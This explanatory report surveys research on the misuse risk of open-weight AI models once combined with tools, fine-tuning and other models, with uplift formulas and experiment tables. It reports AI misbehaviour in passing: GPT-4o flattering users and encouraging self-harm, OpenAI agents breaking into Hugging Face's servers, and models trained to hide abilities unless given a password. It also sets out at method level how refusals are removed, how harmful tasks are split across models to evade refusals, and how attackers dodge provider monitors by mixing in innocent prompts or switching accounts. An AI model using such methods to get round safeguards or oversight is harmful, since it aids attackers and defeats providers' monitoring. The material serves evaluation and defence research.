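# Measuring the misuse risk of open-weight AI models when they are built into larger systems

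## What are open-weight models, and why is testing one alone not enough?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, modify and run on a large enough computer. The weights, or learned parameters, are numbers (billions of them in a large model) that developers adjust during training until the model turns an input, such as a question or a piece of code, into a useful output. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private. Users send requests to the developer's service, where the developer can monitor what they do and cut them off. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models, while Anthropic's Claude is closed-weight.

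Developers, governments and independent researchers try to estimate how much harm people could do with open-weight models, especially through computer intrusion and through biological and chemical weapons. They usually give the model questions or tasks before release and count its successes. But after release, an attacker can train the model further, connect it to tools and pair it with other models, and so use it in a different form from the one the developer tested. The result is a composed system, which means a model together with whatever somebody builds around it.

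*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert advisers, describes a scale of openness. It runs from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and paid access through a programming interface, to downloadable weights and finally to weights released with training data and code. Only models in the last category are properly called "open source", though people often use the term for any downloadable model. Open-weight models come close to the capabilities of frontier models, the most capable of their time. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at roughly eight to ten months on private benchmarks.

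### What a developer gives up on release

A safeguard is any measure against misuse. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers of closed models combine several. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor use afterwards, so that if one safeguard misses a request, another may still stop it. Most of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the service.

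*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards that are lost when a developer releases a model's weights. Filters are separate programs, so a user who runs the model on a private machine can leave them out. The developer has no log of requests to read and no account to suspend. Refusal training stays in the weights, but further training can undo it. Bengio and colleagues report that retraining on fewer than 100 examples has reversed even "unlearning", which aims to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Most users will never need to remove safeguards themselves. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes a model whose refusals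 somebody has removed.

A developer who releases a model's weights also loses the means to correct a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will stop many casual users but won't affect copies people have already downloaded. Closed models can fail too, since users find prompts that get around refusals and thieves could steal the weights. But a developer who discovers misuse of a hosted model can still act on it.

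### What open weights offer

Withholding weights also has drawbacks, including for people who study risk. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a hosted model can change without notice. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions, and nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 comparison because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions of that model. A downloaded model stays the same. Researchers can also examine its internal workings and run it without the hidden instructions, filters and search functions that surround a commercial product. This access is almost essential for measuring what each added part contributes to a composed system.

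Open-weight models also help defenders. CBS News reports that when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for part of its investigation because the guardrails on leading closed models had misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July, argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability that they can inspect and adapt. The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 companies among the signatories by early August.

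Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days that the balance could just as easily favour attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help somebody weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccines and their distribution take years. He asked for safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, rather than a ban on open weights. Both camps have commercial interests in the answer. The defensive argument is strongest in software, where a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it, and applies poorly to fields where a repair takes years. How much a given model would help attackers or defenders needs to be measured, including the effect of what people will build with it.

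### From a model to a composed system

A harmless example shows how the parts add up. Suppose a small firm wants to find the bugs in its own invoicing program and plants 100 known bugs in a copy to measure how well the search works. The scores below are invented.

The firm downloads an open-weight model and pastes in the code one file at a time. The model replies with text. It identifies 15 of the planted bugs but also raises many false alarms, because it cannot run the program to check whether a bug is real. The programmers then train it further on a few hundred of the firm's old bug reports and fixes, after which it identifies 20.

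The next addition is a scaffold, the software that lets a model plan, use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. The scaffold runs in a loop. It sends the model the task and the notes so far, carries out any action specified in the reply, adds the outcome to the notes and starts again. The model acts through tools, which here are a file search, a debugger and permission to run the invoicing program on any input. It can now try an input that should crash the program and drop the idea if nothing happens. The score reaches 45, although the weights have not changed since the further training. Michaelov and colleagues cite a small example from a real system, an experiment in which access to a calculator improved a language model's arithmetic.

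The firm can also add other models. A small, cheap one skims every file and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger one, which may well be a closed model that the firm pays for by the request. This raises the total to 55 bugs. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found a similar gain in hacking-script tests, where weak models working with a frontier model succeeded more often than either did alone. Finally, an engineer tells the system which parts of the program handle money, throws out false alarms and restarts runs that are stuck repeating the same steps. The firm now finds 70 of its 100 bugs, whereas the model it downloaded would have scored 15 in an ordinary test.

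### The quantity evaluators want

An attacker can assemble the same parts for another purpose, so evaluators start from a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they have to work with. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes ordinary users with off-the-shelf tricks, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and actors with the resources of a model developer.

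The threat model fixes a task and a budget B, which covers money, computing time, working hours and skill. Let S(B, M) stand for all the systems that the attacker could build within B when the model M is available, and P(s) for the chance that system s succeeds at the task. The attacker's capability is then the best of those chances:

C(B, M) = the maximum of P(s) over all systems s in S(B, M)

Uplift is how much better the attacker does with the model than with what was available without it:

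Uplift = C(B, M) − C(B, without M)

Uplift by this definition is never negative, because an attacker can always choose not to use M. In the invented example, suppose the same engineer with the same budget could find 50 bugs using older models and ordinary testing software. If the firm can find at most 70 with the new model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Someone who had tested only the bare model would have compared the 15 bugs it found with the engineer's 50 and concluded that it added nothing.

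Even a small computing budget can make a difference. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated attacker eight hours on one data-centre chip, with no outside help, to improve a hacking agent through methods such as repeated attempts, retraining and changes to the scaffold. The agent's success rate on a set of practice tasks rose by more than 40% relative to its starting point. Attackers can also use other people's work. As Tse and colleagues note, a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download.

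Uplift concerns one kind of attacker and one task. To estimate risk, evaluators must also consider how many people would try and how much harm a success would do. Marginal risk is the risk that one release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Absolute risk is the total risk at the capability level reached, regardless of who contributed to it. Small marginal risks can add up. If five releases in a row each added four percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, each might look minor compared with the one before, but together they would raise that chance by twenty points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this accumulation, and developers disagree about whether release decisions should depend on marginal or absolute risk.

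### Why any single test gives a lower bound

A test measures P(s) for one system s. The maximum over all systems is at least as large as P(s), so a success shows that attackers could do at least this well, aside from chance variation in the score. A failure rules out only the tested system, and another system might still succeed. Even a perfectly run test would have this lower-bound problem, however many questions it included.

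Evaluators can raise the bound through elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which lists fine-tuning (further training on a chosen task), better prompts, tools and set-ups with several models. Under that framework, evaluators should put in as much effort as the attackers in the threat model could put in.

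Whether a test finds a model's abilities can depend on the method used. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A tester without the password would have concluded that the models were weak, but fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often brought the hidden ability back. A second experiment used models trained in a way that disrupts their internal processing on forbidden subjects. Prompting was enough to recover the ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning recovered it. Researchers had hidden these abilities on purpose, so the experiments do not measure how often ordinary tests miss something, but they show that even a careful tester who only writes prompts can miss abilities a model has.

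Tse and colleagues want developers to assess the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible by simulating the changes an attacker would make. These simulations give higher lower bounds, although Tse and colleagues describe them as giving tighter upper bounds, because another team with better data or a better scaffold may still get more out of the model. The set of possible systems also grows after release, as people write new scaffolds and publish new models to combine with the old one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what a model can do after such improvements and what its first safety tests revealed. The developer of an open-weight model cannot close that gap by withdrawing the model.

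Test scores can also overestimate danger. Evaluators seldom measure a real attack. Instead, they use a proxy task, which is a harmless or isolated task that stands in for one step of an attack. In a capture-the-flag task, for example, the system proves its success by finding a string of text hidden on a practice machine. Its score is a lower bound on its ability at that task, but it may do much worse on a live network, where defenders notice and respond.

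Uplift is especially hard to measure because it is the difference between two maxima, and tests give only a lower bound on each. The firm in the earlier example found 70 bugs with the new model and 50 without it, for a measured uplift of 20. If it could have found 60 with the old tools by trying harder, the true uplift is 10. An evaluator who tests the new model thoroughly but the baseline carelessly will overstate what the release adds.

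Most developers' testing falls well short of these refinements. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation approaches suited to open weights and checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

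## How can combining models produce harm that no single model would?

A closed frontier model can pass a misuse test because it refuses to do harmful work that it has the skill to do. An older open-weight model whose refusals have been removed will attempt anything, but it can still pass because it does difficult work badly. An attacker who has both may be able to combine the frontier model's skill with the open-weight model's compliance.

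Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, released in 2024 and published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025. Their attacker uses task decomposition, splitting a task into parts and giving them to different models or sending them in separate requests. The frontier model receives only harmless requests and answers them as its developer intended. Because the attacker doesn't have to trick it, even perfect refusal training would not prevent this attack.

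### The threat model

Jones and colleagues describe the attack as a series of turns. The attacker has a set of models, M, and wants an output with some harmful property, such as a program that works but contains a deliberate security flaw. A yes-or-no test r settles whether an output o will do: r(o) = 1 if it has the property and 0 if it does not. At turn n the attacker reads the transcript τ, which lists every model used so far with its prompt and its output, and chooses the next prompt xₙ and model mₙ:

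a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ)

The chosen model returns the output oₙ = mₙ(xₙ). If r(oₙ) = 1, the attacker has won. If not, another turn follows, up to N turns in total.

When M contains only one model, this is the ordinary single-model test. A second model helps only if it is better than the first at some part of the task. In the experiments, one model was more capable and the other was less likely to refuse harmful requests, but a second model could also help by having access to different tools or information.

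The definition also needs a limit on what the attacker can do unaided. Otherwise, someone who could write the flawed program alone could ask any model to copy it out, and that would count as misuse. Jones and colleagues therefore consider attackers who fix a strategy in advance and let it run automatically, and attackers who want something no human could produce. They mostly study the first kind.

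Many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. For example, writing a secure file-upload program takes skill, while weakening one of its checks takes much less. In manual decomposition, a person divides the task, sends the hard part to the frontier model and leaves the harmful part to the weaker one. For tasks with no obvious dividing line, the researchers used automated decomposition. The weaker model writes three harmless tasks that resemble the harmful one, the frontier model solves them, and the weaker model then attempts the original task using their solutions as worked examples.

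### The vulnerable-code experiment

In the main test of manual decomposition, the attacker wants a program with a hidden flaw, perhaps to slip it into a public software project and exploit it later. Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming questions at the level of an advanced class and three possible flaws for each, for a total of 300 examples. The frontier models were three versions of Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). The five weaker models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and two models from Mistral, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

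The frontier model first wrote a sound program from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw, and the weaker model then edited the program to add the flaw. GPT-4 graded the results and counted a success only if the program looked ready to run and the flaw looked exploitable.

In one single-model baseline, a model received the whole task in a single request. In the other, the same model wrote the sound program and then edited it. The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard errors of about three points or less.

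| Model | Alone, one request | Alone, two steps | Editing Claude 3 Opus's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

Llama 2 70B succeeded 2% of the time with a single request, 3% when it did the job in two steps by itself, and 43% when Claude wrote the code and Llama edited it. The two-step baseline is needed because language models often do better when they take a job in stages, which might have explained the gain without Claude. Splitting the job added about one percentage point, and having Claude, the better programmer, do the first step added about 39.

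Refusals don't explain Llama's failure either. It refused to write a script in 46% of the single requests but in only 3% of the two-step runs, so it nearly always attempted the task in the two-step runs and still could not do it. Claude 3 Opus refused every time.

A smaller experiment with image generators gave a similar result. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew a harmless scene, and an open-weight model, Stable Diffusion, edited it into an explicit image. On three sets of 100 prompts, the pair succeeded 14%, 30% and 54% of the time, compared with at most 4%, 2% and 12% for either model alone.

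### Automated decomposition

The gains were smaller when the weaker model had to devise the harmless tasks itself. Jones and colleagues tested models on 130 hacking tasks, each of which a single script could accomplish. Mixtral alone solved 14 with one request, and 28 when it could consult Claude 3 Opus's solutions to related harmless tasks. Mistral 7B solved three alone and eight with Sonnet's help, its best result. On their own, Opus and Sonnet refused nearly every task and solved at most two.

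Claude 3 Haiku refused less often. With a single request, it solved only five of the 130 tasks. In the two-step baseline, where it generated and solved related tasks for itself, it solved 14, as many as Mixtral did alone, so the choice of baseline again affects the result.

In another test, the attacker wanted tweets that would turn particular users against a politician. GPT-4 simulated the users from old tweet histories, so no real person saw the results. Mistral 7B succeeded 47% of the time with a single request, 68% when it split the task into steps and did them all itself, and 72% when it worked with Claude 3 Opus. Almost all of the improvement came from splitting the task, and the four-point gain from adding Claude 3 Opus is about the size of the statistical error. When the same tweets had to work on two users, the success rates were 18%, 25% and 34%, so Claude 3 Opus contributed more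 to the harder version.

### How far these results support the claim

The jump from 3% to 43% is the largest in the vulnerable-code experiment, but it overstates what a sensible attacker would gain, because someone free to choose among these models would start with a stronger one than Llama 2. Mixtral alone reached 25% and Mistral 7B 24%, while the best combination, Mistral 7B with Claude 3 Opus, reached 50%. Access to Claude therefore added about 24 percentage points, roughly doubling the success rate. The same comparison for the hacking scripts gives about 11 points.

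The gain also depended on the partner. Mixtral improved by six points with Opus, which could be due to chance, and did slightly worse with Haiku than on its own. Llama 2 13B stayed near zero because it refused to do the editing in 84% of cases. A real attacker could have removed those refusals first, so the model's score is a poor measure of its skill.

GPT-4 judged the programs by reading their code, and nobody ran them to see whether they worked. This was much cheaper than paying security experts to check 12,000 outputs. Jones and colleagues argue that a grader's mistakes should affect single models and combinations alike. That argument is more convincing for the hacking scripts, where the same weak model wrote the final answer in both set-ups, than for the vulnerable code, where Claude wrote much of the final text and a grader might favour its polish. The image experiment is somewhat reassuring,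 because the researchers labelled those pictures themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which set-up had made them.

The researchers also didn't seriously compare their combinations against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. They made only a weak attempt to persuade Claude to do the whole task, and they concede that better jailbreaks might have outperformed some of their combinations. They can still claim that combining models would remain possible if jailbreaks stopped working.

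The models that Jones and colleagues tested date from 2023 and early 2024. They found that success generally rose as either partner improved, and they expected the danger to grow. Total success may well grow, but the uplift from combining models may not, because a better open-weight model can also do more alone. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), by August 2026 open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made closed models commercially successful. An attacker with one of these models therefore has little reason to ask Claude for a file-upload script.

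### Measuring uplift on harder questions

A test of combinations therefore needs tasks that the attacker's own model cannot do and that the stronger model refuses to do. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that existing tests seldom met both conditions. Two versions of Claude Sonnet refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Brown and colleagues also objected that later frontier models did not refuse the example hacking tasks that Jones and colleagues published.

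Their alternative, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, is a procedure for generating suitable questions. GPT-4.1 rewrites WMDP questions to make them harder and more dangerous. A question stays in the set only if three strong models agree on its answer, Claude refuses it, and weak models usually get it wrong. About 1% of the candidates met these criteria, leaving 50 biology questions. The researchers made another 15 on cybersecurity. They restrict access to the questions because of their content.

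For a set of tasks T, Brown and colleagues define uplift as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model gets right when asked directly. The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, split each question into harmless-looking ones, sent them to the strong model and worked out an answer from the replies. It could send at most twelve requests per question.

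When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 got 1% right because it refused almost all of them. It answered 48% of the sub-questions, and the weak model used those answers to get 45% of the original questions right. The weak model's score rose to 51% after the researchers trained it to split questions better, using 700 harmless examples and 40 minutes on eight data-centre chips. With the best jailbreak they tried, GPT-5 got 19% right. Splitting questions had no such advantage with models that refused less. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a jailbreak reached 89% and splitting reached 82%.

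The comparison between 1% and 51% exaggerates the effect, since refusals count as wrong answers and the published examples have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. When Qwen did every step itself, it scored between 28% and 33%. Like the two-step baseline in the vulnerable-code experiment, this result separates the strong model's help from the effect of splitting the question, and it puts GPT-5's contribution at roughly 15 to 20 percentage points. A test on ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model does not refuse, also suggests that the gain does not come from splitting itself, because splitting a question gave worse results than asking it directly.

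The way the questions were selected limits what these figures mean for risk. Weak models score near chance because the researchers removed the questions that weak models could answer. The test shows that a strong model helps on steps where a weak model needs it, but it does not measure how much of a real project consists of such steps. The answer key is also based on agreement between models, one of which wrote the questions. The uplift was smaller on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them to begin with.

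Experiments with newer models suggest that splitting a harmful task into parts still gets past many refusals. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tried two harmful objectives on nine recent closed models. The average success rate was 19% when everything went into one request, 26% over several turns of one conversation and 37% when each part had its own session, though splitting made no real difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each run stayed within one model family, so the rise measures how well splitting hides the purpose of a request, not what a second model adds.

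*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. For each of 600 harmful aims, an open-weight model without refusals wrote five neutral sub-questions and assembled the replies. The study varied which model answered the sub-questions. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models' replies tended to produce more useful results, as judged by a panel of four language models. GPT-5.2 fully refused only 2% of the sub-questions and partly refused another 19%, and its partial refusals often still contained something the assembling model could use.

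### Whether the provider can notice

Only the provider of the closed model is in a position to notice such an attack, and it cannot see the harmful half, which runs on the attacker's own computer. Brown and colleagues therefore measured detectability as well as uplift, by testing whether a detector could tell sub-questions derived from the refused biology questions apart from those derived from harmless ones. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that the detector rates a random sub-question from the first group as more suspicious than a random one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

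Llama Guard, an open-weight safety filter, scored 0.60 on the sub-questions and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of both raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89. Detection also improved with what Brown and colleagues call a stateful defence. The monitor kept up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts, from any session, and a larger model evaluated them together instead of one at a time. This raised the larger model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86.

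An attacker can respond by hiding the harmful prompts among innocent ones. When one prompt in a hundred was harmful and the researchers set the detector to catch 90% of the harmful cases, only 13% of its alarms were correct. A detector that scored each prompt alone did worse, at under 2%, but a provider with millions of customers could hardly suspend accounts based on alarms that are usually wrong. The defence also depends on the attacker keeping to one account. Opening new accounts takes time and may look suspicious, but it would break up the history that the monitor relies on.

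Later monitors have done better. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), 12 of 14 monitoring set-ups scored above 0.90 on decomposed attacks, and mixing in harmless requests lowered their scores very little. The two benchmarks use different attacks, so comparing their scores gives only a rough measure of progress, but the results suggest that poor detection in 2025 was partly due to weak monitors. Liao and colleagues point out that such monitors usually need the whole history, which an attacker can withhold by moving between sessions or services.

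### Do combinations matter once open models catch up?

All of this assumes that the attacker's own model is clearly weaker than the closed one. The gap has narrowed, but it remains. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. For cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measured the lag of the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3. A closed model can still help an attacker with tasks that only models from the last few months can do.

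Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with much stronger open-weight models in the attacker's role, which narrowed the gap. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the questions both alone and with GPT-5's help, but 85% with help from Gemini 2.5. Llama 3.1 405B went from 34% to 81% with Gemini, but its low starting score was partly due to refusals, which an attacker could remove. Some of the 47-point gain would probably disappear if the baseline model had its refusals removed.

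They nevertheless gave three reasons to keep testing combinations after open models catch up. One is that a compliant open-weight model can stand in for an unskilled person. If a weak model can answer questions with access to GPT-5 that it could not answer alone, a beginner might benefit in a similar way, and the test costs far less than a study with human participants. This reason holds even if no attacker would build that system. But a small language model has different weaknesses from a human beginner, and a beginner in 2026 can also download a near-frontier model. Anyone relying on the result would first need to check it against studies of people.

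Another reason is that a provider may run a model much faster than the attacker could, or connect it to better tools and private data. Brown and colleagues imagine an attacker whose computer produces one token (roughly a word fragment) per second, while the provider's hardware produces a hundred from identical weights. The speed argument is now less persuasive because attackers can also rent fast hardware for open-weight models. Cloutier and colleagues report that one hosting company, Fireworks, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's programming interface handled at the end of March. But renting again involves an outside company that could monitor the traffic. On tools, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) finds that freely available hacking frameworks now supply much of the scaffolding that a suspected state-sponsored group had used in 2025.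 A provider's private data may be its most lasting advantage, since an attacker can't download it.

The remaining reason is that models of similar overall ability can have different strengths. One might know more, while another is better at keeping a long task on course. Reports of real attacks give this some support. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a small criminal operation that broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries early that year. It used one commercial AI service to write tools and plan attacks, and turned to another when it got stuck inside a network. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding attackers who seemed to use several models. One was an influence operation, probably Russian, that had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other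 video generators.

These cases differ from the laboratory attack. Both services AWS identified were commercial, and the break-ins relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages. The attackers mostly failed against well-maintained systems, even with two models to consult. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uncovered a campaign in which the usual roles were reversed. DeepSeek, an open-weight model, ran the attack, and the attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code only to test connections.

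Attackers may also have had easier options than combining models. In the operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, often for openly offensive work. The more capable Fable and Mythos models appeared in only one case, which involved distillation, the training of another model on a closed model's answers. Unlike the experiments, which had single-model baselines, none of these reports estimates how far the attackers would have got with one model. The reports also cover only detected operations, and attackers who send a closed model only harmless requests are among the hardest to detect.

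## How much do tools, repeated attempts and cheap computing power add?

An attacker who has one open-weight model and no stronger model to consult can still get better results by giving it more attempts, changing the software around it or training it further. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, compared five such methods on the same hacking tasks, allowing eight chip-hours for each. The best method produced a gain of more than 40% for under 36 dollars. The implications for real attacks depend on how the researchers counted successes and how hard the tasks were.

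### One agent and five ways to improve it

The agent works on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a program can check the answer at once. It runs in two loops, one inside the other:

1. The agent starts with a description of the task and an empty memory.
2. The model proposes an action, such as running a command. The scaffold carries it out and adds the action and its result to the memory.
3. The agent repeats step 2 until it submits the hidden string or has taken N steps.
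4. If it has failed, the scaffold empties the memory and goes back to step 1, for up to k attempts in total.

The simplest changes are to increase k, the number of attempts, or N, the number of steps in each attempt. An attacker can also change the prompt between attempts. In the experiment, the model read the record of its latest failed attempt and wrote brief advice on what to avoid and what to try. The scaffold added this advice to the task description for the next attempt.

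A fourth option is to train the model on its own successes. The researchers ran the agent on practice tasks and fine-tuned the model on the runs that found the string. The last option is to change the workflow, meaning the order in which the scaffold plans, calls tools and chooses between possible actions. The model again proposed the changes, and the researchers kept whichever workflow scored best on the practice tasks.

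Training and workflow changes use what Wei and colleagues call adaptation compute, which the attacker uses before an attack and can benefit from against many targets. Extra attempts, extra steps and new prompts use deployment compute, which the attacker needs again for each target. Hackers have reason to use both kinds, because they can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked and may earn enough from it to pay for the compute.

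### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Evaluators measure the effect of repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a task. They could estimate it by making k attempts many times over, but that would be expensive. Instead they make n attempts once, count the c that succeed, and work out how often a random choice of k from those n would include a success:

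pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose an agent makes 12 attempts at a task and 3 succeed, for a single-attempt score of 25%. Of the C(12, 4) = 495 ways to choose 4 of the 12 attempts, C(9, 4) = 126 contain only failures. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 126/495, or about 75%. The evaluator then averages this figure over all the tasks.

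Treating 25% as the exact success rate and calculating 1 − 0.75⁴ gives 68%. This shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average, because random errors in the measured failure rate don't cancel out when it is raised to a power. Wei and colleagues usually made 12 attempts per task and used the formula when the agent simply repeated the task. The formula doesn't work for rewritten prompts, because each attempt depends on the one before, so they counted how many tasks the agent had solved by the k-th attempt.

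### When a failed attempt costs little

Pass@k ignores failures as long as one of the k attempts works. This is reasonable if the attacker can reset the target. Somebody looking for a flaw in a downloaded program can restart it as often as they like or run a hundred copies at once. Wei and colleagues call such targets non-stateful. A stateful target keeps the effects of earlier attempts. A login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, and a server may block the address that sent a suspicious request. For stateful targets, the researchers set k to 1 and allowed the attacker only to prepare beforehand and take more steps within the single attempt.

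Many real targets lie in between. Suppose each attempt on a company's network has a 25% chance of success, and each failure has a 50% chance of leading the defenders to lock the attacker out permanently. Even with unlimited planned attempts, the attacker's chance of ever getting in is 0.25 / (1 − 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%. Without lockouts, it would approach 100% as the number of attempts grew.

An attacker can also make repeated attempts where failure matters less. They can buy the same software as the victim, practise on that copy and approach the real network only once. They can also try many victims if they don't need a particular one. The criminal group that broke into more than 600 network security devices in early 2026 could give up on a well-defended company and try the next one, so a locked account was only a minor setback. Pass@k would describe that group's prospects better than those of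 a spy who needs one particular ministry's files.

### What 36 dollars bought

Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model, with an existing scaffold from which they removed the option to give up. Their main tasks came from InterCode CTF, a set of 100 puzzles from a competition for high school students. They dropped ten that were broken or required viewing images, used 54 for practice and kept 36 for the test. With one attempt of up to 20 steps at each task, the agent solved 58% of the test tasks on average. The table shows the result of spending eight chip-hours on each change.

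| Change | Type of computing | What the budget allowed |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Deployment | Up to 33 attempts of 20 steps |
| More steps | Deployment | Scores for a single attempt levelled off at 40 steps, after 2.5 hours |
| New prompt after each failure | Deployment | Up to 15 attempts |
| Training on own successes | Adaptation | One round of training, then up to 3 attempts |
| New workflows | Adaptation | About 2 hours for each workflow tried, then up to 3 attempts |

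Rewriting the prompt after each failure worked best. A relative gain of 40% raises the success rate from 58% to above 81%, or from about 21 of the 36 tasks to about 29.

Much of this gain would have appeared without rewritten prompts, because the baseline is a single attempt and the improved agent had up to 15. If all 36 tasks had been equally hard, a second attempt alone would have raised the success rate from 58% to 82%. The tasks differ in difficulty, so a second attempt must add less than that, but the calculation shows that a 40% gain is modest when one side has more attempts. Rewritten prompts did beat plain repetition, both with the same number of attempts and at equal cost, and that margin is the part of the gain that comes from learning from failure.

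Comparing many attempts with one is still fair when the attacker can reset the target. One evaluation on all 36 tasks cost about five dollars, and repeats cost less because the agent could skip tasks it had already solved. Few attackers would stop after the first attempt, and an evaluator who did would have badly underestimated the agent. But the 40% does not measure uplift, because that would require the evaluator to also spend 36 dollars on the best system an attacker could build without Qwen.

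The gains are smaller against stateful targets, where the attacker gets one attempt. Training on only 33 successful runs improved the agent on tasks it had not seen, as long as the researchers stopped after five passes through the data. After ten passes, the agent's attempts became more alike, so repeating them helped less. Training also took most of the budget. Wei and colleagues conclude that attackers with little money gain mainly from deployment compute, and so mainly against targets they can reset.

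The test set has only 36 tasks, so each one is worth almost three percentage points. The researchers' error bars cover variation between repeated runs on these tasks, but not variation from which tasks are in the set. Including that would add a standard error of up to eight points to the 58%. The researchers also used test scores to pick the best settings, which inflates the result slightly. Extra attempts and steps also helped on two harder sets of 200 and 40 challenges, so those gains aren't limited to school puzzles. The evidence for the other three changes comes only from InterCode. Overall, the experiment is good evidence that a single cheap run understates what an agent can do, but it provides only weak evidence about how often the improved agent would break into real systems.

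It may also understate what attackers can do. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, the methods were simple, and the rules barred web searches, human advice and help from any stronger model.

### Toolkits built by experts

Most attackers are under no such rules and can add, for example, software that already contains an expert's knowledge. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) measured how much such software helps with attacks that spread through a whole network. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines, some of them modelled on real breaches such as the 2017 theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax. They counted an attack as a success if it reached at least one important machine or data file in any of five trials.

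Existing hacking agents, which let the model type commands directly, did badly. Between 47% and 90% of the best one's actions had nothing to do with the goal, depending on the model and the network. It also made mistakes in carrying out relevant actions, and its memory filled up with pages of output.

In Incalmo, the model chooses among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs written by the researchers carry them out. Other programs record what the attack has found and work out which routes are open. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, compared with 3 for the same model with a command line and an expert's prompt. Successful attacks took under an hour and cost at most $15 in model use.

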